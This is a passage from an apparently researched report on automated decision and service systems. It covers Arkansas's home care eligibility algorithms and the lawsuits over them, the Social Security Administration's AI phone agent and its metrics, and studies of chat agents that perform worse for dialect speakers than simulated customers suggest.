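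Legal Aid argued that nurses could go back to choosing the hours. In June 2018 the department asked CMS about this, and George Failla, a senior official there, replied by email that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban objected that federal regulations did not require a formula, and that Arkansas nurses had set the hours until 2016. Both points can be right, because Failla's email concerned the method that Arkansas had promised when CMS approved the merged programme. CMS paid about 70% of the cost and could withhold that money if the state broke those terms.

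The court's order also caused problems. That same week, the department had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people overdue for their annual assessment. An emergency rule that kept the old hours for existing users and let nurses exceed the formula for new ones might have avoided much of this, if CMS had agreed.

### The replacement system

Arkansas replaced the formula in January 2019. Nurses from Optum, a private contractor, visited people and asked up to about 400 questions, and software used the answers to decide whether they were eligible at all. Partway through that year, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the new system had found 951 of 3,047 people (31%) ineligible for ARChoices. The rate was 37% for new applicants and 27% for people who had previously qualified. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a later account by the lawyers who fought both systems, gives the rate for people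 on the programme as 30%.

Officials had told legislators in December 2018 that anyone eligible before the change would still be eligible after it. The main test was the same. A person had to need extensive help with one of three tasks (eating, using the toilet and moving from place to place) or limited help with two. But the new tool measured the need for help differently and had stricter rules for dementia. Martha Chaney, an 87-year-old with dementia, needed reminders to eat and got lost in the hallways of her assisted living home. Optum assessed her as ineligible for the state's assisted living programme, which used the same tool.

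De Liban said that when his clients were reassessed, the result changed in at least three or four cases. The number is small and the clients had lawyers, but the changes cast doubt on the system's consistency, which was why Arkansas had chosen it.

*Elder v. Putnam* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, sets out Ginger Elder's allegations. She had been getting about 30 hours of care a week when Optum assessed her in January 2019. The state found her ineligible, and she appealed in time to keep her care until a hearing, as the law allowed. The state stopped it anyway for two months, then reinstated about 30 hours. Her lawyers said that the computer automatically ended a person's benefits by the tenth day after the notice unless several separate offices entered paperwork to stop it. At least 30 people had allegedly lost care this way.

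The state eventually settled with Elder and two others for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix the appeals process, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. In a 2022 notice, the Arkansas Department of Human Services proposed continuing care automatically during an appeal unless the person opts out. This default is better because people would keep their care if an office forgot to act.

Arkansas still uses the Optum-era assessment to decide who qualifies. A state nurse then writes each person's service plan, using a form that sets standards for tasks and hours, and authorises the care. The Arkansas Department of Human Services (2025) called this arrangement "business as usual". Nurses therefore have some say over hours again, but within limits that can still produce large cuts. Benjamin Taylor, one of Elder's fellow plaintiffs, said that his plan had reduced his care from 137 hours a month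 to 86.75 without any explanation he could understand.

### The same answers in five places

Osman and colleagues tested how much a person's eligibility for home care depends on where they live. They obtained the formulas that four states and Washington, DC, use to decide eligibility. All five start from interRAI's home care assessment, so the researchers could run one person's answers through each formula.

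The person had received care in Missouri for years until the state changed its formula and found them ineligible. They had heart failure, lung disease and diabetes, had survived a stroke, and were incontinent and in severe pain. They needed limited help with personal hygiene and with dressing their lower body, and someone to set things up for several other tasks.

| Place | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
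| Nebraska | Eligible | Matched one of four profiles of need |
| Mississippi | Eligible | 87.5 points; 50 needed |
| Washington, DC | Ineligible | 7 points; 9 needed |
| Missouri | Ineligible | 9 points; 18 needed |
| New Jersey | Ineligible | Matched none of three profiles |

The formulas disagree because each uses different answers and scores them differently. New Jersey's uses 12 questions and Nebraska's uses 72. In Missouri, needing someone to supervise a bath earns no points, while being unable to get out of bed earns 18, enough to qualify on its own. A person who needs limited help with three daily tasks qualifies in New Jersey but would get only three of the nine points needed in DC.

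Arkansas was not in the comparison. The state's main test would probably have excluded this person too, since they needed only set-up help with walking and using the toilet.

The comparison covers only eligibility, not how many hours each place would provide. Osman and colleagues also chose someone Missouri had just turned down, so disagreement was more likely than it would be for a typical applicant. A person who needed total help with every task would presumably qualify in all five places. But the example shows that a reliable assessment does not guarantee an objective final decision. All five formulas were applied to the same answers, and the results differed because officials and their contractors had chosen different cut-offs.

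Osman and colleagues conclude that no such formula can be good, and they want a universal right to home care. That would remove the eligibility cut-off, but a programme with a limited budget would still have to divide up hours, and they accept that people might have to set priorities among services. A more modest change would make the cut-offs less abrupt. Mississippi already reviews anyone who scores between 45 and 49 points, just below its threshold of 50. The reviewer can consider facts the score doesn't reflect, though a person who scores 44 because the nurse assessed them on a good day gets no review.

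Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that a person can win back their own care on appeal while the formula goes on producing the same result for others. So lawyers have continued to challenge whole systems. In May 2026 Nicholas Bessey, a Nebraskan with developmental disabilities, sued his state over a new assessment system that his lawyers say uses an algorithm to cut home care. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities Backed by Four Nonprofits Sues State* (2026) says he wants the court to require an objective assessment process, which Arkansas said it was introducing ten years earlier.

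## The automated phone agent at the US Social Security Administration

Callers to the US Social Security Administration's national helpline talk to software first, whereas in Arkansas a nurse visited and questioned people before software sorted them into levels of care. About 74 million people receive Social Security benefits, including 11 million who receive disability payments, so the helpline's callers are more likely than most people to be old, ill or hard for a machine to understand.

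### From a caller's words to an answer

After a phone agent turns a caller's speech into text, it typically matches the text to a purpose on a list, such as checking on a claim, and then plays the answer or carries out the task linked to that purpose.

The Social Security phone agent first asks callers how it can help. It can answer 74 frequently asked questions, according to *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. Other automated services confirm benefits, report the status of a claim and order replacement Medicare cards. During business hours, a caller can say "agent" to ask for a member of staff. If the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call back.

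A rare question is most likely to go wrong at the matching stage. One common method gives each purpose a score, s, for how well it fits the caller's words, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(sⱼ)

Only the gaps between the scores affect the result. Suppose the software recognizes three purposes for a call. One caller asks how to repay an overpayment, which is one of the three, and another asks how to prevent an overpayment, which is not.

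| Purpose on the list | Score, "repay" | Probability | Score, "prevent" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying an overpayment | 8 | 84% | 3 | 84% |
| Reporting income | 6 | 11% | 1 | 11% |
| Estimating a benefit | 5 | 4% | 0 | 4% |

Nothing on the list fits the question about prevention well, but the software gives the repayment answer with the same apparent confidence as it would for a good match. Developers can reduce this problem by adding a "none of these" option or requiring a minimum score.

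The agency's software may work differently, but callers describe much the same result. John McGing, a former Social Security employee in Maryland, called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments. Preventing them matters because the agency recovers money it decides it should not have paid, and in April 2025 it set the default deduction for most benefits at half of each payment. McGing told KFF Health News, in *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, that he got canned answers to generic questions whatever he said, and that pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only when the software "glitched or whatever".

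A client of Community Legal Services of Philadelphia wanted to know whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, but the phone agent talked about a federal railroad retirement programme and domestic partnerships. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, published by AARP, the American lobby group for older people, reports this case and AARP's own test of about 25 calls. In the test, which AARP called unscientific, the agent sometimes failed even on basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and sometimes confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate payment for people with little money.

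### The launch in 2025

The agency moved its helpline to a new telecommunications platform in August 2024 and introduced the phone agent in April 2025, while it was reducing its staff by more than 12%. Former officials told KFF Health News that the Biden administration had tested such a tool and decided it was not ready. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the chief information officer at the time, said her team wanted to make the tool's answers consistent and accurate by cleaning up the policy data behind them. She described the new leadership's approach as "let's go fast and fix it later". The agency did not reply to KFF Health News' questions.

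Kristen Dama, a managing attorney at the Philadelphia legal aid group, told AARP that the agent had improved dramatically since its launch, though it was still one of many complaints she heard. Some of her clients have cognitive or mental health problems and need a trained person to help them work out what to ask.

Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 benefits specialists at 32 organisations between July and September 2025 for *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*. Many had trouble getting past the agent at first, and one lawyer said that callers who could not find "the right words" did not get through. Within a few weeks most had learned which word to repeat until a person answered, and one then described the system as "pretty manageable". Specialists ring often enough to learn this, but a claimant who rings twice a year may not. The study did not include people without a representative.

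### Speech that the software mishears

The whole process depends on the transcript. Researchers usually judge transcripts by their word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. The rate for typical speech is now below 5%.

Researchers testing speech recognition on people who stutter have to choose between scoring it against a verbatim transcript, which keeps every repeated sound, and an intended transcript, which gives the sentence the speaker was trying to say. A speech therapist may want the verbatim transcript, but a phone agent needs the intended one. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 speech recognition models on 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stutter. Measured against the intended words, the best model had an error rate of 13.85%, OpenAI's Whisper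 had 16.13%, and the other nine ranged from 24% to 73%.

In one recording the speaker meant "just kind of bureaucratic stuff", and the best model wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self". One added word and one wrong word, measured against the five intended words, give an error rate of 40%. The measure can also exaggerate the harm, since it counted "20" as an error for "twenty". The model that was best at verbatim transcripts ranked only fifth at transcribing what speakers meant to say, so an agency that chose a model from a single published score could easily pick the wrong one.

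Dysarthria, weakness or poor control of the speech muscles, can make speech much harder for software to recognize. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The leading services had error rates of about 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service had an error rate above 51% for severe dysarthria. Instructing OpenAI's GPT-4o to transcribe word for word cut its error rate for severe cases from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped switching into other languages.

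| Speakers | Systems | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speech | Current services | Under 5% |
| People who stutter | 11 models | 14% (best) to 73% (worst) |
| Mild dysarthria | Leading commercial services | About 1% to 2% |
| Severe dysarthria | All eight commercial services | Over 51% |

Eight speakers are too few to give a reliable rate for any one condition, and newer software may do better. But the speakers used a head-worn microphone, which probably gave clearer sound than a phone line would. Alsayegh and Masood put the prevalence of dysarthria at 170 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 126,000 people on Social Security would have it. The true number is probably higher because the agency pays benefits to so many people with diseases that cause dysarthria.

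If errors fell on words at random, a ten-word request would be transcribed without a mistake 60% of the time at a 5% error rate, 22% of the time at 14%, and less than once in a thousand at 51%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the last figure is too low, and software can often guess a caller's purpose from a few correct words. Guessing works much less well for a rare request, whose meaning may depend entirely on one unusual word.

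Neither study tested people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to find or order words. A low word error rate would be less reassuring for them, because even a perfect transcript may not contain enough information to identify the request. For example, someone who wants to report a change of bank may only be able to say "money" and "new". Regional dialects can also cause problems, even for text-based agents.

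Callers can also get stuck when they ask for a person, because the software has to recognise the word "agent". Software that mishears one person's "agent" once is likely to mishear it again, so some callers would probably need more than the two or so attempts that a 51% error rate implies on average. Savin and colleagues describe a man with a speech disability who went to a benefits specialist's office for help getting past the phone agent, which could not understand him. They recommend letting callers use a traditional menu instead or go straight to staff. A key that always leads to a person would be a cheap way to do this, whether or not callers have a legal right to human help. It would do less for people who cannot easily use a keypad, so the agency would also need to transfer anyone whose speech the software repeatedly failed to recognise.

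### Callers who give up

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the helpline received about 94 million calls. The audit counted 35 million as handled by automation and 33 million by staff. Callers abandoned most of the rest, and about 3 million got a busy signal.

Containment, the share of contacts that end without reaching staff, is a useful measure of cost but a poor measure of help. The agency comes close to equating containment with help in its figures. It counts callers as served by automation if they used the automated system and were not routed to staff, and as having abandoned the system only if they hung up before giving a response or completing a task. Someone who hears the answer to a different question and gives up therefore appears to count as served.

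Dama told AARP that the software hangs up on callers when it treats their question as answered. In 2025 four senators asked the agency how the software determines that a question has been answered before it hangs up, according to *Warren, Wyden, Sanders, Gillibrand Demand Answers on “Reckless” AI Tool Rollout* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

Between May and September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up inside the automated system before getting anything from it. The agency's figures imply that automation served about 10 million over the same months, so more than a quarter of the calls that ended in the automated system ended before the caller received any answer. Some of these people will have dialled a wrong number or changed their minds. The count excludes callers who gave up after hearing an irrelevant answer, and their number is unknown.

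Containment can also fall when the service improves. Suppose 1,000 people call, the agent helps 360, and 40 more hear a useless answer and hang up. The other 600 reach staff, so containment is 40%. If the agency changes the software to recognise those 40 unusual questions and transfer the callers, containment falls to 36% and staff have 640 calls to answer. Callers are better served, but the figures for containment and waiting time both get worse. One lawyer told Savin and colleagues that she suspected waits had shortened partly because the barriers kept people out of the queue.

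The share of calls handled by automation also depends on which calls the agency includes. In July 2025 the agency said the agent handled nearly 41%. AARP reported that automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September, or 31%. But in the audit, 5.1 million is the number of callers served that month, so adding the 911,000 calls abandoned in the queue would lower the share to about 27%. In October 2026 the agency reported 40% for fiscal 2026, but that figure includes "intelligent call routing" as well as automated answers, so it may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

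### Waits counted as zero

The agency's preferred measure of its phone service is the average speed of answer, which it defines as the average time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to staff. It records a wait of zero minutes for callers who accept a callback when the system first offers one. In fiscal 2025, nearly three-quarters of the calls staff handled were callbacks.

People who stayed on the line that year waited an average of 59 minutes, and people who chose a callback waited an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes, according to *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, an article on the government technology news site Nextgov.

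| How the caller reached staff | Calls | Average wait | Wait counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on hold | 9.3 million | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Took a callback | 23.8 million | 111 minutes | 0 |
| Both | 33.1 million | 96 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 17-minute result is close to the published average of 15.9 minutes. Reaching a person took about six times as long on average.

The inspector general found that the published figure is accurate by its own definition. Waiting for a callback is also much less unpleasant than spending an hour on hold. But the Social Security Administration's press release on the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), calls the figure the "average wait time" and says it fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September. That month, people on hold waited 19 minutes on average and people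 who took callbacks waited just over an hour.

A change in the number of callbacks can change the average even if time on hold stays the same. If half of the callers had taken a callback in fiscal 2025 instead of nearly three-quarters, the average would have been about 30 minutes with the same 59 minutes on hold. This makes comparisons between years risky. The inspector general also did not check the figures for 2024, when the agency mostly used a different phone system.

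People who share a phone, or have a prepaid one with few minutes left, can also easily miss a callback. The system tries three times and then counts the call as abandoned. It also cancels any callback that staff have not made by the end of the day. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote town on the coast of Alaska, needed to update her bank details. She told AARP that she asked for a callback and never got one. The agency's website then locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial, and her payments had stopped. The nearest field office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's office eventually sorted out the problem.

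Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026) reports that the agency's field offices in Alaska now answer nearly twice the share of calls than before and that mobile teams visit remote areas. These changes could help someone in Taylor's position more than a faster helpline would.

### The agency's case and the missing evidence

The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, argues that automation lets staff concentrate on complicated cases and that people can still choose to speak to a person. He cites improvements in the agency's service. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives the average speed of answer as 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, down from 28 in fiscal 2024. The agency also reports no busy signals for six months and its highest answer rate in more than a decade. Waits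 at field offices fell by more than 30%, and initial disability claims took 40 fewer days to process.

Figures that the Social Security Administration gave Congress in 2026 provide better support for this case than the speed of answer does. They compare the same seven months, October to April, in two fiscal years:

| Calls, in millions | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the helpline | 48.2 | 48.3 |
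| Served by helpline staff | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Served by helpline automation | 6.7 | 13.2 |
| Not served | 25.2 | 12.2 |
| Served by field office staff | 14.7 | 11.8 |

Between 2024 and 2026, helpline staff served 40% more callers, although the number of calls hardly changed. Field office staff served 20% fewer callers by phone, but the two groups together served about 12% more. The share of helpline calls that ended without service fell from 52% to 25%. An atypical caller therefore had a better chance of speaking to someone in 2026 than in 2024.

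Human staff seem to deserve much of the credit for the shorter waits, though. The average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes in June 2025, two months after the phone agent arrived, and dropped to 7.5 in July, when the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office workers a day to the helpline. *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from CBPP, a left-leaning Washington research group, says the agency later moved hundreds more staff to the phones, many with a few hours' training. A caller with a simple question may never notice their limited training, but a caller with McGing's question could well get a quick answer from someone who does not know the rules. Several of Savin and colleagues' respondents described promptly reaching people who could not help them.

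The speed of answer has since fallen so far that it is hard to interpret. The Cibola Citizen, a local paper in New Mexico, reported the agency's figure for July 2026 as 0.6 minutes. If hardly anyone was waiting, the system would rarely have offered callbacks and the true wait would also have been short. But the average would be just as low if nearly everyone had taken a callback. Callback times would show which explanation is right, but the agency stopped publishing them in the summer of 2025 and, according to CBPP's analysis from early 2026, had not resumed. Bisignano had told legislators that figures on waits were "discouraging" and might put people off calling.

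None of these numbers measures how atypical callers fare. In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said their problem was solved on the first contact, but the survey goes only to people who spoke to staff. People who dealt only with the software can comment on the website, but this is of little use to those who called because they cannot use it. Surveying a sample of these software-only callers would be an improvement if the agency also offered the survey by mail or in person, because an automated phone survey would miss people who struggle with the phone agent.

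Repeat calls would be easier to count. If someone gets an automated answer and another call comes from the same number within three days, the answer probably did not help. The agency could compare the repeat-call rates for the 74 stock answers and review those with the highest rates. This method would miss people who gave up, and it would wrongly count separate calls from people who share a phone.

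The agency could test the software directly by having people who stutter, or who have dysarthria or aphasia, make scripted calls with common and rare requests. It could record how many got the right answer and how many reached staff when they asked, and it would need separate results for each condition and severity. The agency says it already reviews transcripts of callers' conversations with the software, but a transcript contains only the software's interpretation of what callers said. To find speech recognition errors reliably, reviewers would have to listen to the recordings.

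## A retail chat agent tested with speakers of different kinds of English

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave speakers of different kinds of English the same errands to complete with a chat agent that handles orders for an imaginary online shop. The agent completed 50.6% of errands for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Developers usually test such agents on simulated customers played by another model, but testing this agent that way did not reveal the gap.

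### An errand with one right answer

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the shop for *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. The shop's records cover 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text so that it can write its own. It works from a written policy and has 15 software tools. Seven change the records, for example by cancelling an order or correcting an address. The others look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a member of staff.

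The policy lets the agent cancel or modify an order that is still pending, and return or exchange items from an order that has arrived. The agent can do this only once per order, and can exchange an item only for another version of the same product.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows her either the return or the exchange. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. At the end of the conversation, software makes two checks, scores each one 0 or 1, and multiplies the scores:

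result = (the final records are exactly right) × (the agent gave the required information)

The agent passes only if it returns the bottle, refunds the right credit card, changes nothing else and mentions both amounts. An agent that handled the return correctly but never mentioned $41.64 would fail, just like one that returned the wrong item. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy but could still pass, because the software does not check for confirmation.

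Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final state of the records could be correct. This lets software grade the test without a human judge, but it also removes some of the vagueness of real customers' requests.

### Why the customer is usually another model

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, play Mei Davis. It received her instructions, which the agent could not see, and chatted with the agent until it ended the conversation. In 2024 this cost about 23 cents a task for the simulated customer and 38 cents for the agent. Seshadri and colleagues, who tested with human participants, expected them to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. A simulated customer also words the same request a little differently each time, so developers can repeat a task many times and see how often the agent gets it right.

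An agent's score depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on all 115 retail tasks with four different models as the customer. Its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could therefore raise the score by almost nine points by switching the customer model, without improving the agent.

### Eighteen errands and real customers

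To find tasks of varying difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues ran the retail test five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. In one of the easiest, the customer wanted the cheapest available desk lamp, with the price difference going to a gift card. In one of the hardest, the customer wanted to change a newly bought 500 ml water bottle to a 1,000 ml bottle from another recent order, and would accept a different material if that one had sold out.

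The researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in each group they planned to compare. They asked each person to do two harder tasks and two easier ones with the GPT-4o agent, writing as they normally would. The American groups were white participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English.

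| Age of American participants | SAE speakers | AAVE speakers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. In their model, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, they were about 3.5 times as high for SAE speakers.

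The figure for the oldest group is much less certain than the overall one, because only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over took part, in 88 conversations. Even if each conversation were independent evidence, the true gap in that age group could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 31 points. A fairness audit with groups this small would have the same problem. The direction is more certain, because the gap appears at every age.

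Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent completed 46.2% of tasks for participants in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but with about 40 people per country, the study could have missed a real difference of five or six points.

Seshadri and colleagues relied on people's own descriptions of their everyday English, which do not show how much AAVE they typed in the chat. Every AAVE speaker in the comparison was Black and every SAE speaker was white, so the study cannot fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. All 18 tasks came from one fictional shop, and participants acted out assigned requests rather than their own. The agent was a model from May 2024, far behind the best ones today.

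### How the simulated customers hid the gap

The agent succeeded with simulated customers 50% of the time on average, because the researchers chose 18 tasks with simulated success rates spread evenly across 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. That average almost exactly matches the agent's success rate with SAE speakers, but is more than ten points higher than its rate with AAVE speakers. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would get a single success rate, with no groups to compare.

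Even where the average is right, the simulation can be wrong about individual tasks. Seshadri and colleagues measured this with a calibration error, which they adapted from a standard check on whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with human customers at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. A score of 0 would mean the simulation matched the human success rate at every level. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so an overestimate at one level cannot cancel an underestimate at another.

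For the American participants as a whole, the error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it managed 39.0% with people. Each level made up about a sixth of the conversations, so these two levels contribute:

(30.8 + 21.0) ÷ 6 = 8.6 points

That is more than half of the total. If the minus signs had been kept, the two errors would have largely cancelled, leaving 1.6 points.

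The error was 11.7 for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was lowest for SAE speakers, at 13.0, and highest for AAVE speakers and Indian participants, both at 18.9.

Some of this error comes from the method. A task that failed five times out of five may have failed partly by chance, so a second round of simulated customers would probably have done better on it too. Small groups also add noise, and with 40 people even a perfect simulation would get an error score of about 5 by chance. But these problems cannot explain much of the difference between the two dialect groups, because both were compared with the same simulated results.

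The simulated customers also wrote differently from people. About 39% of their messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thank you", compared with about 20% of people's messages, and they asked questions nearly twice as often. Among the people, SAE and AAVE speakers hardly differed on these measures. Both groups were polite in 19% to 20% of messages and wrote about 12.5 words per message, so politeness and length do not explain why the agent did worse for AAVE speakers.

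Telling the simulated customers to be less polite made them represent AAVE speakers and participants in India and Kenya more accurately, but SAE speakers and Nigerians less accurately. It also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. Giving the simulated customers a typical local name and a home city reduced the calibration error for India by 7.9 points, raised it for Kenya by 8.6 and barely changed it for Nigeria. Without human results to compare against, a developer could not tell which of these changes had helped.

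### What went wrong in the conversations

The researchers also counted how often each kind of error occurred. One conversation can contain several.

| Error | Simulated customers | SAE speakers | AAVE speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action with wrong details | 32.2% | 25.2% | 39.0% |
| Required action missing | 17.8% | 18.5% | 23.0% |
| Extra action | 5.6% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Required information missing or wrong | 31.4% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

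Most of the gap between the dialect groups is in the first row. The agent often took the right kind of action for AAVE speakers, such as an exchange, but got details wrong, such as the replacement item. This happened in 45.8% of conversations with AAVE speakers aged 55 and over. A developer who worked only from the simulated conversations would think missing information was almost as big a problem as wrong details, but with real customers it was much less common.

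Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone in 22 of the conversations with simulated customers and the customer alone in 18, compared with 11 and 28 in the conversations with people. They attribute the difference to people being ambiguous, misunderstanding the agent and only partly following instructions.

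That does not excuse the agent, because customers forget to mention things in real shops too, and good staff ask. The count combines all the human participants, so it doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood AAVE speakers or failed to ask them for details they had left out.

### Newer agents and other customers

Newer agents still do worse with people than with simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States talk to an agent running on GPT-5.2 across the full set of 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time, compared with up to 77.8% when models simulated the customer.

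The conversations suggest why. Of the messages people sent, 29% were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o sent as a customer. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant who was returning an air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The simulated customer with the same task answered in full sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers, and prompting one model to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall.

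Zhou and colleagues also found that customers often disagreed with the pass rule, judging 70.6% of the failed conversations successful and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some disagreement is expected, because customers cannot see when the agent has recorded the wrong item. The 11-point gap between SAE and AAVE speakers is therefore a gap in correct records, and the gap in their satisfaction could be larger or smaller. Zhou and colleagues do not break their results down by dialect, and 89% of their participants spoke English as their main language.

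The newest evidence on other kinds of English comes from *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), which reworded requests to software that handles email while keeping each task the same. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on questions about an email archive and on two sets of tasks, ToolTalk and WorkBench, that required using software tools. The table shows the change in the model's success rate, in percentage points.

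| Wording of the request | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (success rate) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Hint instead of a direct request | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |

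All four varieties lowered the score on the email questions by more than chance would explain. On the other two tasks, only Singapore English did so on both, and Indian English did so on ToolTalk. A program wrote the dialect versions by applying as many recorded features of each variety as it could, to create a deliberate worst case. The test did not include AAVE, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the retail result.

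On ToolTalk and WorkBench, requests phrased as hints lowered performance more than any dialect did. With formal wording, the share of WorkBench tasks in which the agent used no tool at all rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. In general, the agents left out required actions, with no clear rise in wrong ones. A customer may not notice a missing action until, for example, a refund fails to arrive. Of the three models that Chen and colleagues compared, the one that did best on the original wording also had significant drops in the most conditions.

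Age is harder to assess without real people. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, the average completion score across nine models fell from 0.689 for the original request to 0.402 when a simulated older user made it. But it fell almost as far for simulated young users, to 0.414, and it fell to 0.504 for simulated experts. In the retail study, real SAE speakers over 55 did slightly better than those under 35. The two studies used very different tasks, but a model's portrayal of an older customer may have little to do with how older customers write.

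Voice agents must also handle noise and accents. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested them on errands of this kind, turned into phone calls. They completed 31% to 51% of tasks in clear audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents, while a text agent completed 85%.

Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Multilingual*, ran such calls in six languages, with simulated callers and models from OpenAI and Google. Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi calls did about as well as English ones, but success was 18.8 points lower in Korean and 9.5 points lower in Mandarin. Much of the drop came from failures to identify the caller. The agents found the customer's record in 81% to 85% of English calls, 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls and only 26% to 56% of Korean calls. Callers correctly gave their family name first, and the agents often entered it as the given name. The agent may then tell a caller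 that the shop has no such customer, and repeating the name more clearly will not help. This fault is much easier to fix than a general weakness in understanding Korean, but a developer could not find it from the overall success rate alone.

### Getting it right every time

A single-attempt success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent completes the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. For example, an agent that succeeds on five of six attempts has a single-attempt rate of 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and only five of them contain no failure, so its estimated rate for four attempts in a row is 33%.

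GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but under 25% on all of eight tries. The drop would be much steeper, to 2%, if the agent had the same 61% chance on every task. It must therefore do some tasks quite reliably and others hardly ever.

Recent models are far more consistent, but not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four that differ only in small details. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. They averaged 85.8% when a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four versions correctly on each of four tries. If their errors had been scattered at random, that average would have been about 60%.

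The questions involve no customers, policies or tools. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The results therefore do not measure how often a current chat agent would mishandle an order. Two findings are still relevant to unusual requests. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and ignored what had changed, or accepted a false premise. Kelly and colleagues also found that different models tended to fail on the same version of a question, and in one group, 15 of the 18 failed on the same one. So a customer whom one company's agent fails may do no better with a competitor's.

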